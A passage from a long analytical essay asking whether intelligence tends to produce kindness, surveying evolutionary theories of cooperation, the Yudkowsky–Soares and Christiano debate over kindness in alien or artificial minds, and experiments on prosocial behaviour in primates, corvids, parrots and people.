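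The proportion might have to be extremely low. Olum has a similar difficulty explaining why we do not live in a vast civilisation, and considers whether advanced civilisations might each be a single individual. That would not solve the problem under weighted sampling, because one vast mind still counts for a great deal. Olum thinks the best available explanation is a series of obstacles. If each of nine obstacles stopped nine civilisations in ten, only one in a billion would get past them all.

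### Being misled early

The doomsday argument would have misled early humans, as the previous section described. Bostrom replies that if all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans, 90 percent of them will be right. Pereira could similarly reply that if every conscious mind assumes its own level of intelligence is typical, most experience will belong to minds that are right.

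But if superintelligent minds do arrive, every human who used the argument will have been wrong. The comment about 10^50 machines describes two universes with equal numbers of humans, only one of which goes on to contain conscious machines. Humans who follow SSA will be almost certain that they are in the other one, and half of them will be mistaken. Another commenter replies that hardly any observers are mistaken if we count all of them. That is true, but nearly all the observers who are right are machines, and we already know that we are not machines.

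### What it would show about intelligence

If the argument worked, it would show that most conscious experience belongs to minds of roughly human size or smaller. Pereira also infers that human-level intelligence must evolve fairly often on planets with animals, since otherwise animals would have nearly all the experience and our position as humans would be improbably privileged.

Neither conclusion is evidence about what intelligent minds want. Superintelligent minds could have 99.9 percent of all experience in a future where they look after humans, or in one where they farm them. Finding yourself human is equally improbable in both, so it doesn't favor either. Kind minds might keep more humans alive, which would raise the human share of experience. But we also know that we live before any superintelligence exists, and the share of experience that comes this early could be equally tiny in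 both futures.

The reasons superintelligence was rare might reveal something about values. Some species might destroy themselves in wars, others hold back out of concern for their descendants, and others fail at the engineering. All three would leave superintelligent minds equally scarce, so we cannot use the argument to tell a violent species from a careful one.

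## Was human kindness a likely product of evolution or an accident?

Premise 4 of the argument from the human case is that human intelligence helps to explain human values. To judge it, one needs to know where those values came from and whether the same causes would operate on another planet. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), suggests starting with a value that humans hold and asking whether biological and cultural evolution systematically favour it. If they do, the value is probably common among intelligent species, but if it arose by coincidence, it is probably rare.

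Oesterheld asks this question because he thinks civilisations too far apart ever to communicate should each do some good by the others' standards, and for that they need a rough idea of what the others want. He illustrates the reasoning with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. A player gets more by taking the $5, whatever the others do, but each player ends up with $38 if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone takes. Oesterheld argues that each player should give, because her own choice is evidence of what the others will choose. In the same way, he argues, a civilisation that does good by the others' standards can expect similar thinkers elsewhere to be doing the same.

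He warns against just-so stories, plausible explanations invented afterwards for why some human habit was bound to evolve. It is just as easy to invent a story in which the habit was a fluke. Anyone who starts from human values will also overlook values that no human has.

### Relatives, partners and reputations

Care for kin is the easiest case to explain. *Evolution of Cooperation* describes how the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that natural selection favours helping a relative when *r* > *c*/*b*. Here *c* is the reproductive success the helper loses, *b* is the reproductive success the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Full siblings have an *r* of 1/2, so a gene for helping them can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. First cousins have an *r* of 1/8, so a cousin has to gain more than eight times what the helper loses. Sterile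 worker ants have no offspring, but they pass on the genes they share with their queen by helping her breed.

This rule doesn't refer to humans or intelligence, but it does require something like genes. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Extraterrestrial Life May Not Seem Entirely Alien* (2021), the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum argues that natural selection must operate wherever complex life exists, because complexity can build up only if useful changes persist and harmful ones disappear. He is less confident about kinship, because nobody knows what aliens have in place of genes. If they are related to one another in a very different way, their social lives may be very different too.

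The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that selection can favour helping even a non-relative who later returns the favour. Suppose two individuals meet, and after each meeting they have a probability *w* of meeting again. Each can give the other a benefit *b* at a loss of *c* to itself. If both help for as long as the other does, each gains *b* − *c* per meeting over an average of 1/(1 − *w*) meetings. A cheat who never helps gains *b* only once. Reciprocating therefore gains more when (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which simplifies to *w* > *c*/*b*. This condition would be the same on any planet. If *b* is four times *c*, the two need only a better than one-in-four chance of meeting again.

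Reputation extends reciprocity to individuals who may never meet twice. *Altruistic behaviors and cooperation among gifted adolescents* describes how third parties see or hear how someone has behaved, and help those who are known to help others. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in a correction to *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths*, found that the payoffs have exactly the same structure as in direct reciprocity, except that the probability that others know an individual's record replaces the probability of meeting again.

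Reciprocity is better at sustaining cooperation than at starting it. In Ito and Tanimoto's analysis, direct and indirect reciprocity reduce the temptation to exploit a helpful partner, but not the risk of helping a partner who gives nothing back. Kin selection, competition between groups, and networks in which individuals deal mainly with their neighbours reduce both. A lone reciprocator among cheats loses *c* each time she meets a new one, so a population of cheats can persist. Some species might therefore never begin to reciprocate, even though reciprocity would be stable once they had.

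On Earth, though, cooperation has evolved many times. *Evolution of Cooperation* mentions social insects, plants and their pollinators, and cancer cells. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* cites examples of direct reciprocity among birds, mammals and bacteria, although biologists still debate its importance. These cases lie outside our own ancestry, so the selection effect does not guarantee them, which makes them good evidence that cooperation evolves readily.

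Explanations of human kindness based on reciprocity are poor evidence for premise 4. Bacteria can reciprocate without any intelligence, so if human kindness came from reciprocity, it came from repeated dealings among the same individuals. An intelligent alien that lived alone would not have developed kindness this way.

Intelligence may still affect which form of cooperation a species develops. A species with perfect memory, for example, might have little use for gossip. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated players on simple social networks who repeatedly chose whether to cooperate or cheat. Direct reciprocity won when players had unlimited memory. When their memory was flawed, strategies that relied on reputation won instead and sustained cooperation. The best of these used information from groups of three players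 who were all connected to each other.

### Sharing when it costs little

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, adds a reason for cooperation to increase as a species becomes richer. Vallstrom imagines two pairs of foragers. In each pair, one brings home a large haul and the other finds nothing. In the first pair, the lucky forager shares, so both survive, and her partner shares with her when their luck reverses. In the second pair, the lucky forager keeps everything and her partner starves, so nobody is left to help her when she later finds nothing.

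Sharing is worthwhile here because food has diminishing returns. The last kilogram of a large haul matters much less to its owner than to someone with an empty stomach. Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of a forager's food is worth the same to her. If she has 16 kilograms and gives 4 to a partner who has 1, she loses 0.42 of a doubling and her partner gains 2.32. The partner's gain is 5.6 times her loss, so by the rule above, sharing is worthwhile if the chance of meeting again is more than 18 percent. A partner who already had 16 kilograms would gain only 0.32, less than the forager loses, so sharing would not be worthwhile even if repayment in kind were certain.

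Vallstrom extends the argument to alien societies much older than ours and to advanced AI systems. He expects them to help others who ask, if helping requires little sacrifice. He also expects them to see little point in colonising whole galaxies, which would explain why nobody has noticed any alien societies.

The evidence he collects from humans is mixed. In one study he cites, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. But in dictator games, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the division, people give away a smaller share as the sum grows. He also cites research suggesting that people have become less prejudiced against other species, while the number of animals slaughtered per person keeps rising.

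Even if richer societies do cooperate more, the foragers share with partners who might one day share with them. Oesterheld's conclusion has a similar limit. He is reasonably confident that many extraterrestrials care about satisfying the preferences of some other agents, such as innocent agents "capable of reciprocating". That criterion would exclude pigs, and it could exclude humans too if the extraterrestrials were advanced enough to need nothing from us.

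### How people may have come to care

A selfish trader with a good memory could do everything described so far, so concern for strangers needs further explanation. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer one in which luck plays a large part.

In one account, our ancestors had to work out which of their neighbours were friends and which were about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor had a similar brain of her own, so she could imagine having her neighbour's beliefs and wishes and notice what she would then do. Evolution never fully separated this imagining from a person's own feelings, so people wince when they see someone drop a rock on his toe. Natural selection may later have led people to apply the same ability to themselves, which gave them the idea of a self.

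Timing also mattered, because our ancestors needed allies before they were clever enough to calculate what each ally was worth. They relied instead on crude feelings. Friendship, romantic love and love of family blurred into a general goodwill that they could feel toward almost anyone.

An alien species might not have needed either of these accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine one that was good at mathematics before it began to live in large groups. Its members know by instinct exactly how much ancestry they share with another individual, such as 50 percent or only 12.5 percent. They form other alliances by explicit agreement. They would obey Hamilton's rule far more precisely than humans do and would have no loosely directed affection that could extend to strangers.

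Yudkowsky and Soares also find some sense in the old science-fiction idea of intelligent insects that cooperate with each other and feel nothing for humans. Worker ants are much more closely related to their queen than the members of an equally large human organisation are to one another. A species this closely related could cooperate in huge numbers through kinship alone, without needing the general sense of alliance that was useful to our ancestors.

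Soares has described other substitutes for kindness. A being could earn trust through a long record of honesty or a mind that others could inspect, or it could merge with its allies. Even a species that adopted some of its partners' goals would have to settle many details, such as how far to adopt them, how long to stay patient, what counts as cheating and how to spot a fake. He thinks humans settled these in a very particular way, and that a species that settled them differently might not seem kind to us at all.

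Culture adds further accidents. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Christian universalism with a part in ending slavery. They suggest that this belief may have spread partly because it made Christians care about the souls of distant foreigners and send missionaries to convert them. A different species would have reacted differently to each event, and the differences would have accumulated. They say they would be nervous about meeting aliens partly because some odd turn in human history may have been vital to the idea of kindness towards everyone.

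### How lucky the accidents were

Yudkowsky and Soares call their account of empathy a guess, and they say the real story is probably more tangled, with roots that may go back long before primates. An older origin would make empathy less of a human peculiarity. (The next section looks at what other animals do.)

Their argument also shows only that evolution could have taken another route, not that it usually would. By their own account, the wince evolved because it was an easy shortcut for animals whose neighbours had the same kind of brain. But members of nearly every social species have the same kind of brain as each other, so the shortcut should be available on most planets where such species evolve. Exact kin accounting looks harder, since it requires an animal to reliably tell a half-sister from a cousin.

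Soares lists three conditions that he thinks widened human concern. People's success depended on more than their relatives, they could not calculate exactly how much each interaction was worth to them, and selection had too little time to narrow their concern again. None of these sounds especially rare. In the models of reciprocity, many social species have a reason to deal with non-relatives, and human cooperation reaches well beyond the family, as *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* points out. Any mind that evolved gradually was once too simple to calculate the exact worth of each interaction. And if culture usually changes faster than genes, a species could go from its first tools to its first telescopes before selection had narrowed its concern much.

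Crude rules that benefit strangers are also found in animals not known for high intelligence. *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity and generalised reciprocity rules* is about mothers that nurse other mothers' calves. Generalised reciprocity means helping anyone after someone has helped you. An animal that follows this rule does not have to remember who helped it, and may next help an animal it has never met.

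Some people go further and argue that real concern is useful in itself. If pretending to care worked better than caring, one would expect sociopaths to have taken over the human population, and they have not. People are fairly good at noticing when somebody wants a deal but does not care about them, so the most convincing way to seem caring may be to care. Soares replies that this describes humans, who cannot let others inspect their minds. Beings who could prove their intentions directly might be perfectly trustworthy without caring about others.

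Soares repeatedly calls niceness unnatural. One reader objected that it appears often and reliably in nature, and suggested that he call it contingent instead. They may not disagree much. Helpful behaviour clearly recurs, but Soares is mainly interested in the motive behind it and in whom it covers. Another species could behave towards its partners as we do without having the same motive or helping the same range of others.

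The same kind of explanation works for less attractive traits, such as cruelty. A species that relies on reciprocity has to keep cheats from gaining an advantage, and a crude urge to hurt cheats could extend to people who have cheated nobody, much as crude goodwill extends to strangers. If such crude feelings are common among newly intelligent species, cruelty may be common too.

### Ideas that every mind might find

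The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky offers a way to tell which ideas evolution is likely to reach everywhere. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), he describes an experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow on Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a short list of rules. They examined the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most fell into a loop. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly adding one symbol to a string.

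Minsky concludes that any mind that evolves by trying out simple processes will soon come across arithmetic. It will find the same arithmetic as ours because no slightly different version exists. If you took away the number 4, 2 + 2 would need another answer, and every other sum would have to change to fit. He calls this the sparseness principle. He suspects the same is true of ideas about objects, causes and goals, and adds that every mind needs such ideas to manage its limited time and materials.

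Hamilton's rule and the condition for reciprocity follow from the arithmetic of fitness gains and losses, so by Minsky's test one might expect evolution to arrive at them repeatedly. Kindness does much worse on this test if Soares is right about the details, because evolution could instead produce any of its many close variants, such as kindness only towards one's own species, kindness towards anyone who looks young, or kindness that runs out after a week.

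Minsky argues that we could converse with aliens "provided they are motivated to cooperate", but he makes no claim about kindness. He calls his own arguments "very weak" and allows that beings far more advanced than we are may have concerns we could not understand. The only welfare he mentions in his list of what intelligent problem-solvers need is the problem-solver's own.

Kershenbaum expects much more overlap. He thinks the rules of evolution constrain social life much as physics constrains the design of wings. A species cannot build a radio telescope unless many individuals can exchange a very large number of ideas, so it needs language. Curiosity and communication must also have been useful at earlier stages of its evolution. Long before humans wrote scientific papers, they sang and told stories because this helped hold groups together, and he thinks aliens may well have done so for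 the same reason. He admits that aliens could have rockets but no literature.

This is a good reason to expect curiosity, at least the useful kind, but a weaker reason to expect concern for strangers, because people can build a telescope together while caring only about their pay.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks Kershenbaum claims too much. In *A Zoologist's Guide to Our Past* (2021), Hanson quotes a passage from the book in which aliens very probably have families and pets, read and write books, and look after their children. Hanson is willing to believe that predation, social life and language come before advanced technology, and that aliens had a history broadly like ours up to our stage. But he estimates we will meet them in roughly a billion years, and expects deliberate design to replace natural selection within about a thousand years. By the time we met them, they would have spent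 many millions of years redesigning themselves.

Kershenbaum answered that he and Hanson did not disagree much. He had limited his predictions about life after biology to one chapter, and as a zoologist he was also interested in life without technology. The argument from the human case has to consider both Kershenbaum's reasoning, which bears on what a species is like when it first becomes intelligent, and Hanson's objection, which bears on whether it stays that way.

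### Ten accidents or ten causes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are far too confident that kindness is rare. He asks only whether a species would use a tiny part of its resources, perhaps a millionth or even a trillionth, to let weaker beings have what they want. Humans kill cows because they gain something by it, but they would not do it for no reason. He thinks humanity would devote well over a millionth of its resources to protecting whatever weak creatures existed.

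A preference that small reduces fitness so little that natural selection would barely act against it. Christiano also argues that a mind with many different preferences has many chances to include at least one that is kind. Oesterheld likewise thinks the messiness of human morality makes evolutionary sense and expects to find it in other civilisations. If Christiano and Oesterheld are right, intelligent aliens are unlikely to be single-minded.

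Christiano argues that any species about to build a machine more powerful than itself would want to know whether the machine would be kind, so people did not pick kindness because humans happen to have it. Like the earlier point about wanting kind neighbours, this reduces the worry that the trait was chosen after seeing that humans have it, but it does not make humans a fair sample.

Yudkowsky has named about ten accidental features of human history that contributed to kindness, including the need to trade favours, the inability to keep exact accounts, the use of empathy to predict others, and religion. He takes the length of the list as a sign that other species would probably not develop kindness. Christiano's best reply is that if each feature adds some kindness by itself, a longer list makes it less likely that a species would have none, and aliens would have other sources of kindness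 that humans lack.

Suppose there are ten such features and each occurs independently in half of all intelligent species. If any one of them is enough for a little kindness, all but one species in 1,024 will have some. If all ten are needed, only one in 1,024 will, and if at least seven are needed, about 17 percent will. So we can't estimate how common kindness is from the list alone. We also need to know whether each feature produces some kindness by itself or only in combination with others.

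The answer may depend on the amount of kindness. Wincing at someone else's pain presumably produces a little concern even without religion, which fits Christiano's claim about tiny amounts. The conviction that every feeling creature deserves to be happy could easily require several features at once, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear that aliens will lack this kind of kindness. Both sides could be right about the kind they have in mind.

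Soares also doubts whether humans are kind even in Christiano's modest sense. There are many ways to care about what a weaker being wants, and some would be horrible for it. He suspects that if humans met a young alien civilisation, they would try to teach it the meaning of friendship when it had asked for something else. Christiano replies that most people would try something different if they saw that a creature hated their help.

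Farmed animals are an awkward example for both of them. As Christiano says, people spend money on protecting animals, so they have some preference for kindness. But another participant in the argument pointed out that people spend far more on eating animals. A small preference for kindness protects the weak only when no stronger preference conflicts with it.

### Guesses about aliens, and what people do with them

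Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be "only saddened, not shocked" to find that 1 percent of aliens cared about beings like us. They give 1 percent as a low figure that would not surprise them, not as their best estimate. Others in the debate say Yudkowsky guessed about 5 percent for kindness among evolved aliens. One of them recalls that he later called something like kindness fairly common among evolved creatures. Another raised their own estimate above 5 percent after reading Christiano's argument.

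All of these are guesses. Nobody has derived them from a model of how minds evolve, and they are not all about the same thing, since a species may be kind to its own members without caring about humans. Soares guesses that most aliens would not be happy to see us, that many would trade with us grudgingly but kill us if we were weaker, and that fewer would be friendly. He thinks sadistic aliens are probably rare, but notes that humans are a precedent for sadism and that it is hard to be confident either way with a sample size of 1.

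Such figures depend heavily on what people believed beforehand. Suppose that either 90 percent or 1 percent of intelligent species are kind, and that humans, who are kind, are a fair example of intelligent species. Someone who started with even odds should now give the next species an 89 percent chance of being kind. To end up at 5 percent, they would have to start out about 1,900 to 1 against the 90 percent hypothesis. The story about accidents would need very strong support to justify those odds, and the people who proposed it call part of it a guess. The other way to defend the 5 percent is to deny that humans are a fair example.

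People nevertheless use these guesses when thinking about serious decisions. Soares infers that humanity should not destroy itself in the hope that aliens will make better use of the universe. Oesterheld recommends promoting values that many civilisations probably share, such as concern for others regardless of nation or species, over values peculiar to one group. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of this line of research lists work up to 2025, but says the subject is not currently a priority for the centre.

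Christiano has considered when people should be willing to hand the future to an AI that does not share their aims. He would call such an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than take a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an AI that does what people want and a 10 percent chance of extinction. One candidate, which he admits is implausible, is a civilisation that evolves inside a computer simulation of a planet like Earth. He guessed that finding a good successor could recover 25 percent of the value people would otherwise lose by building an AI with the wrong aims, and said more thought might move the figure to zero or above 90 percent.

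To avoid rewarding a ruthless civilisation, he would release a civilisation only if it would have made the same offer to others in its place. If one civilisation in ten passed this test, the builders would have to run ten simulations on average to find it. If only kind civilisations passed, they would need 20 on average if the guess of 5 percent was right, or 100 if the guess of 1 percent was right. With a reliable test, the rarity of kindness would therefore only affect how many simulations the builders had to run. But another researcher objected that people understand alien evolution and alien societies too poorly to predict what a civilisation would do once it had real power. The researcher added that learning to predict this might be about as hard as building a trustworthy AI.

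## Does intelligence go with kindness among animals and among people?

Researchers can test whether monkeys, crows and students help one another, whereas nobody can check guesses about aliens. If intelligence produces kindness, as premise 4 of the argument from the human case suggests, more intelligent species should tend to help more, and more intelligent people should tend to be kinder. The premise would be hard to believe if neither pattern existed, though finding either one would not prove it.

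### Monkeys that feed each other

Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave the same test to 24 groups of primates from 15 species. An experimenter placed a treat on a sliding board outside the cage. An animal could pull a handle to bring the board within reach, but the board slid away when the animal let go, and the treat was too far from the handle to grab while holding on. So the animal that pulled got nothing, but another member of the group could eat the treat.

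The team counted deliveries only in the last two of five sessions, after every animal had had plenty of chances to learn that pulling did not feed it. In control sessions the board was empty. If a group kept delivering food, the team later put a fine mesh in front of the food, because an animal that pulls to feed others should lose interest when nobody can eat.

A group of lion tamarins, small South American monkeys, delivered the treat in almost 99 percent of trials in its last session. Lion-tailed macaques and ruffed lemurs delivered none. The best predictor of a species' score was how much its members help care for others' infants. Brain size, the team's rough measure of cognitive ability, was a much worse predictor, and species with larger brains helped slightly less. On the team's measure of fit, infant care scored 19.9 points better than brain size among the non-human species, which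 means odds of about 20,000 to 1 that infant care is the better predictor.

The humans in the study were kindergarten children in Zurich, aged four to seven. They helped about as much as the results for other primates would predict, given how widely humans share childcare, so the children's intelligence was not needed to explain their score. However, giving treats to classmates is very different from concern for strangers, where adult reasoning might matter more.

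A marmoset's brain weighs about 8 grams, compared with almost 400 for a chimpanzee's. According to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*, captive marmosets may give away up to 80 percent of the food they get in sharing tests, and adults often call the young over to take it. This kind of generosity doesn't require great intelligence.

The evidence that shared childcare is the cause is weaker than the odds suggest. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014* notes that the team tested only one group each from 11 of the 15 species, so an unusually generous or selfish group could misrepresent its species. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid* adds that all the species in the sample that raise their young cooperatively, except humans, belong to a single family. Another trait of that family might explain why these species help.

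Burkart and colleagues also suggest that a willingness to help without being asked came first, and allowed our ape ancestors to develop language, teaching and joint projects. In their theory, this willingness grew when our ancestors began sharing childcare, perhaps when they moved into the savannah, where the young could not find enough food for themselves. Marmosets became helpful too, but they lacked an ape's cognitive skills to build on.

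If this is right, premise 4 reverses cause and effect, since kindness helped to produce human intelligence. Part of the argument would still hold, because if shared childcare were the usual route to high intelligence, most highly intelligent species would be kind, at least to their own group. But the link between intelligence and kindness would depend on shared childcare, so a species that became intelligent in some other way might not be kind at all.

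### Self-control

Brain size predicts at least one useful ability, though a defender of premise 4 could object that it is a poor measure of intelligence. As *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes, Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two tasks. In the first, an animal got used to finding food in one place, then watched someone move it and had to resist searching in the old place. In the second, it learned to take food from the side of an opaque tube, then had to do the same with a transparent tube instead of lunging at the food it could see. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, and the size of a species' social groups was not a strong one.

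The review questions whether such tasks reveal how self-control evolved, and the link with brain volume may not hold for all animals. *Self-control has a social role in primates* notes that, on this measure, the link is significant only among monkeys and apes. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds are about as good as great apes at holding back a movement, although their brains are much smaller. But brain size did not predict helping among monkeys and apes, where it does seem to measure something relevant.

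Self-control could help an animal act kindly, since the animal at the handle has to turn away from food it wants. But self-control is equally useful to a cat waiting for a mouse. Burkart and colleagues found that primates whose groups often split up and rejoin, a habit that researchers associate with self-control, were no more helpful than other primates.

### Parrots and crows

Birds are a separate test because their intelligence evolved largely independently of ours. *African grey parrots help each other in times of need*, an article in The Conversation by Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern, describes an experiment they published in 2020. They taught parrots to exchange metal rings for pieces of walnut, then put two birds in neighbouring compartments. One bird had ten rings but no opening to trade them through, while the other had an opening but no rings.

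African grey parrots passed rings to their neighbour, but passed fewer when the next compartment was empty or when the neighbour could not trade the rings either, so they seem to have understood what the rings were for. Blue-headed macaws passed very few, and tried to move the rings close to the experimenter's hand whether or not another bird was there.

*Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* (Massen, Lambert and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar test of eight young ravens. Each raven received 40 bottle tops over four sessions. Five of the eight never passed one to their partner, and the group passed 16 out of 320. They also pushed 13 through when there was no raven on the other side, so the 16 may not have been gifts. When the ravens could trade the tops for dog biscuit, they traded 318 out of 320.

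The parrots swapped roles after each trial, and a grey parrot gave more rings to a partner that had given it more. Massen and colleagues deliberately prevented the ravens from repaying each other, so the raven result is weaker evidence than it seems that a clever animal can lack kindness. In Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues' *Assessing African grey parrots' prosocial tendencies in a token choice paradigm* (2019), eight grey parrots chose between a token that fed only the chooser and one that fed both birds. They did not favour their partner while the roles stayed fixed, but according to the Max Planck Society's *Prosocial and tolerant parrots help others to obtain food* (2020), they quickly learned to choose the generous token once they took turns. Some of the parrots' generosity therefore looks like reciprocity, which a selfish animal could also show. Taking turns cannot be the whole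 explanation, because the macaws also took turns and still gave little.

Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020), in *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, adapted the primate test for eight species of the crow family. A bird that landed on a perch tipped a seesaw and brought food within reach of the others, but could not eat any itself. The table gives the share of the food that each group delivered, counting only birds that landed more often when landing helped the others.

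| Species | Do birds other than the parents help raise the young? | Nesting | Food delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure-winged magpie | Yes | In colonies | 98% and 64% |
| Carrion crow | Yes | In territories | 57% |
| Eurasian jackdaw | No | In colonies | 33% |
| Rook | No | In colonies | 2% |
| New Caledonian crow | Probably not | In territories | 70% and 0% |
| Common raven | No | In territories | 21% |
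| Large-billed crow | No | In territories | 16% |
| Siberian jay | No | In territories | 0% |

Shared care of the young again went with helping, though mainly among females. Among males, nesting in colonies mattered more. The samples are small. One bird provided all of the 70 percent in the first group of New Caledonian crows, and the overall result was no longer reliable when the team left out the jackdaws. Still, the table gives no sign that the cleverest species help most. Ravens and New Caledonian crows are famous for solving problems, but three of the four groups that delivered the most food were from species that raise their young cooperatively.

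The outcome also depends on the test, so one failed test is poor evidence that a species is selfish. Azure-winged magpies and carrion crows did well on the perch test, but *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports that neither species helped when the birds had to pass tokens.

Fairness does not consistently go with intelligence either. Grey parrots did not seem to mind when another bird got a better reward for the same work, whereas primates often become angry and refuse to continue. Von Bayern suggests that parrots are more tolerant because they pair for life, so it matters little if one partner occasionally gets more.

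### Apes and octopuses

Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest relatives and have brains of similar size, so a difference in kindness between them would probably have little to do with intelligence. Field researchers have seen chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring groups many times but have almost never seen bonobos do so. In experiments, chimpanzees have fetched out-of-reach tools for each other, and bonobos have helped strangers.

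Other experiments make the contrast less clear. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* reports that adult bonobos failed to help in two tests, including the one Burkart and colleagues used. Chimpanzees have often ignored a partner's interests when choosing between trays of visible food, but they help more when the partner asks. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* describes a study in which chimpanzees could pull out a peg to send another chimpanzee a reward, and did so more often when the other actively requested one. Burkart and colleagues accept that great apes may help in response to need, but they think apes other than humans lack the habit of helping unasked, which monkeys with much smaller brains have.

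Octopuses are the clearest case of cleverness without much social life. Most live alone, and many will eat smaller octopuses. A mother guards her eggs and usually dies at about the time they hatch. This is care for kin, but an octopus has almost no opportunity to benefit from being kind to anyone else. So a fair amount of intelligence can evolve without any concern for others beyond kin. Someone who thinks that kindness comes from reasoning about right and wrong could reply that octopuses can't reason this way, and neither, as far as anyone knows, can ravens. That reply protects premise 4 from the animal evidence, but it means we can test the premise only on humans.

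### Test scores and generosity

The link between intelligence and kindness looks stronger among people than among other animals. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) used official records on 1.2 million Swedes to compare cognitive test scores with three kinds of behaviour. According to Uppsala University's summary, *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025), a score one standard deviation higher, or about 15 IQ points, went with a 40 percent higher chance of giving to charity, a 31 percent higher chance of voting and a 14 percent higher chance of owning an environmentally friendly car.

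Elinder and Erixson compared twins with different scores, in case clever people simply come from richer or more public-spirited families, and the associations remained. The psychologist Steve Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Are More Prosocial*, adds that income explained little, if any, of the link. Comparing twins does not remove every other cause, since one twin might have been ill as a child or had better teachers, but the comparison is much stronger evidence than a simple correlation.

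It is less clear how much this has to do with kindness. People can vote for cruel policies, and they can buy an electric car because it is cheap to run. Of the three, giving to charity is the closest to concern for strangers. If 10 percent of people with average scores gave, 14 percent of those scoring one standard deviation higher would. Intelligence leaves most of the differences in generosity between people unexplained.

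Intelligence may also affect whom people help more than how much they care. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) compares people's abilities with their attitudes to helping. Its subjects include effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. Better reasoning and greater empathy both usually went with helping that was impartial and effective. The links with how helpful people said they were in everyday life were often weaker, and some were negative. One explanation is that reasoning directs a concern people already have, for example by persuading them that a distant child matters as much as a nearby one. Another possibility is that the self-reports are inaccurate.

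### Cooperation that pays

Economists have studied the question with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) describes an experiment in which university students played the game repeatedly. Each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. After every round there was a 75 percent chance of another round with the same partner. Proto and colleagues grouped the students by higher and lower scores on an intelligence test, without telling the students how the groups were chosen.

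In the first few games, the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated equally often. By the end, the higher-scoring groups cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time and the lower-scoring groups only about 40 percent. This gap arose mainly because students in the lower-scoring groups more often defected just after both players had cooperated, and their partners then retaliated.

These defections were usually mistakes even from a selfish point of view. Defecting against a cooperative partner gained a player 2 units immediately. If the partner then defected for the rest of the game, the player earned 23 fewer units in each later round. There were three later rounds on average, so the player gave up 69 units to gain 2. A purely selfish player who understood this would cooperate.

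Two further results suggest that the higher-scoring students were better strategists, not more caring people. When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to 50 percent, cooperation was low in both kinds of group, apart from one unusual session. And when they asked the students why they had cooperated, higher and lower scorers were equally likely to agree that it felt right or made them feel nice. But the higher scorers did not exploit the others. In mixed groups, the earnings of the two tended to converge.

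Students also cooperate more at colleges with higher average scores on the SAT, a common American admissions test. *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a meta-analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which cooperation was 5 to 8 percent higher for every extra 100 points in a college's average score.

In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that players cooperated less when they could see each other's intelligence scores, because the more intelligent players trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a second game, where the players had to agree on one of two outcomes and each preferred a different one, the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. These results give some reason to doubt that a much more intelligent being would be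 considerate towards us, although a player can distrust a partner who makes mistakes without wishing them ill.

If people cooperate only as a strategy, they should stop when cooperating cannot benefit them. Kanazawa and Fontaine, in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested this with 68 people, mostly students at the London School of Economics, who played once against a partner they would never meet. Of the players with above-median intelligence scores, 37 percent cooperated, compared with 53 percent of the others. Kanazawa and Fontaine suggest that people evolved among neighbours they would meet again, and that the more intelligent players more easily understood that this game was different.

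The sample is too small for much confidence. Eleven of 30 higher scorers cooperated and 20 of 38 lower scorers did, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five. An analysis of the exact scores was statistically significant, but only narrowly. Other experiments had different results. In one that Kanazawa and Fontaine cite, in which one player moved first, the more intelligent first movers cooperated more, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for willingness to take risks. In another, Chinese children's intelligence had no effect on how altruistically they played several simple games.

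The repeated games are still the most careful experiments on intelligence and cooperation, but they support a narrower conclusion than premise 4 requires. They show that intelligence helps people cooperate when cooperation is an instrumental goal. To show that intelligence makes other people's welfare a final goal, we would need evidence that more intelligent people are more generous when they can expect nothing in return. The Swedish donations come closer to this than any of the games.

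### Crime

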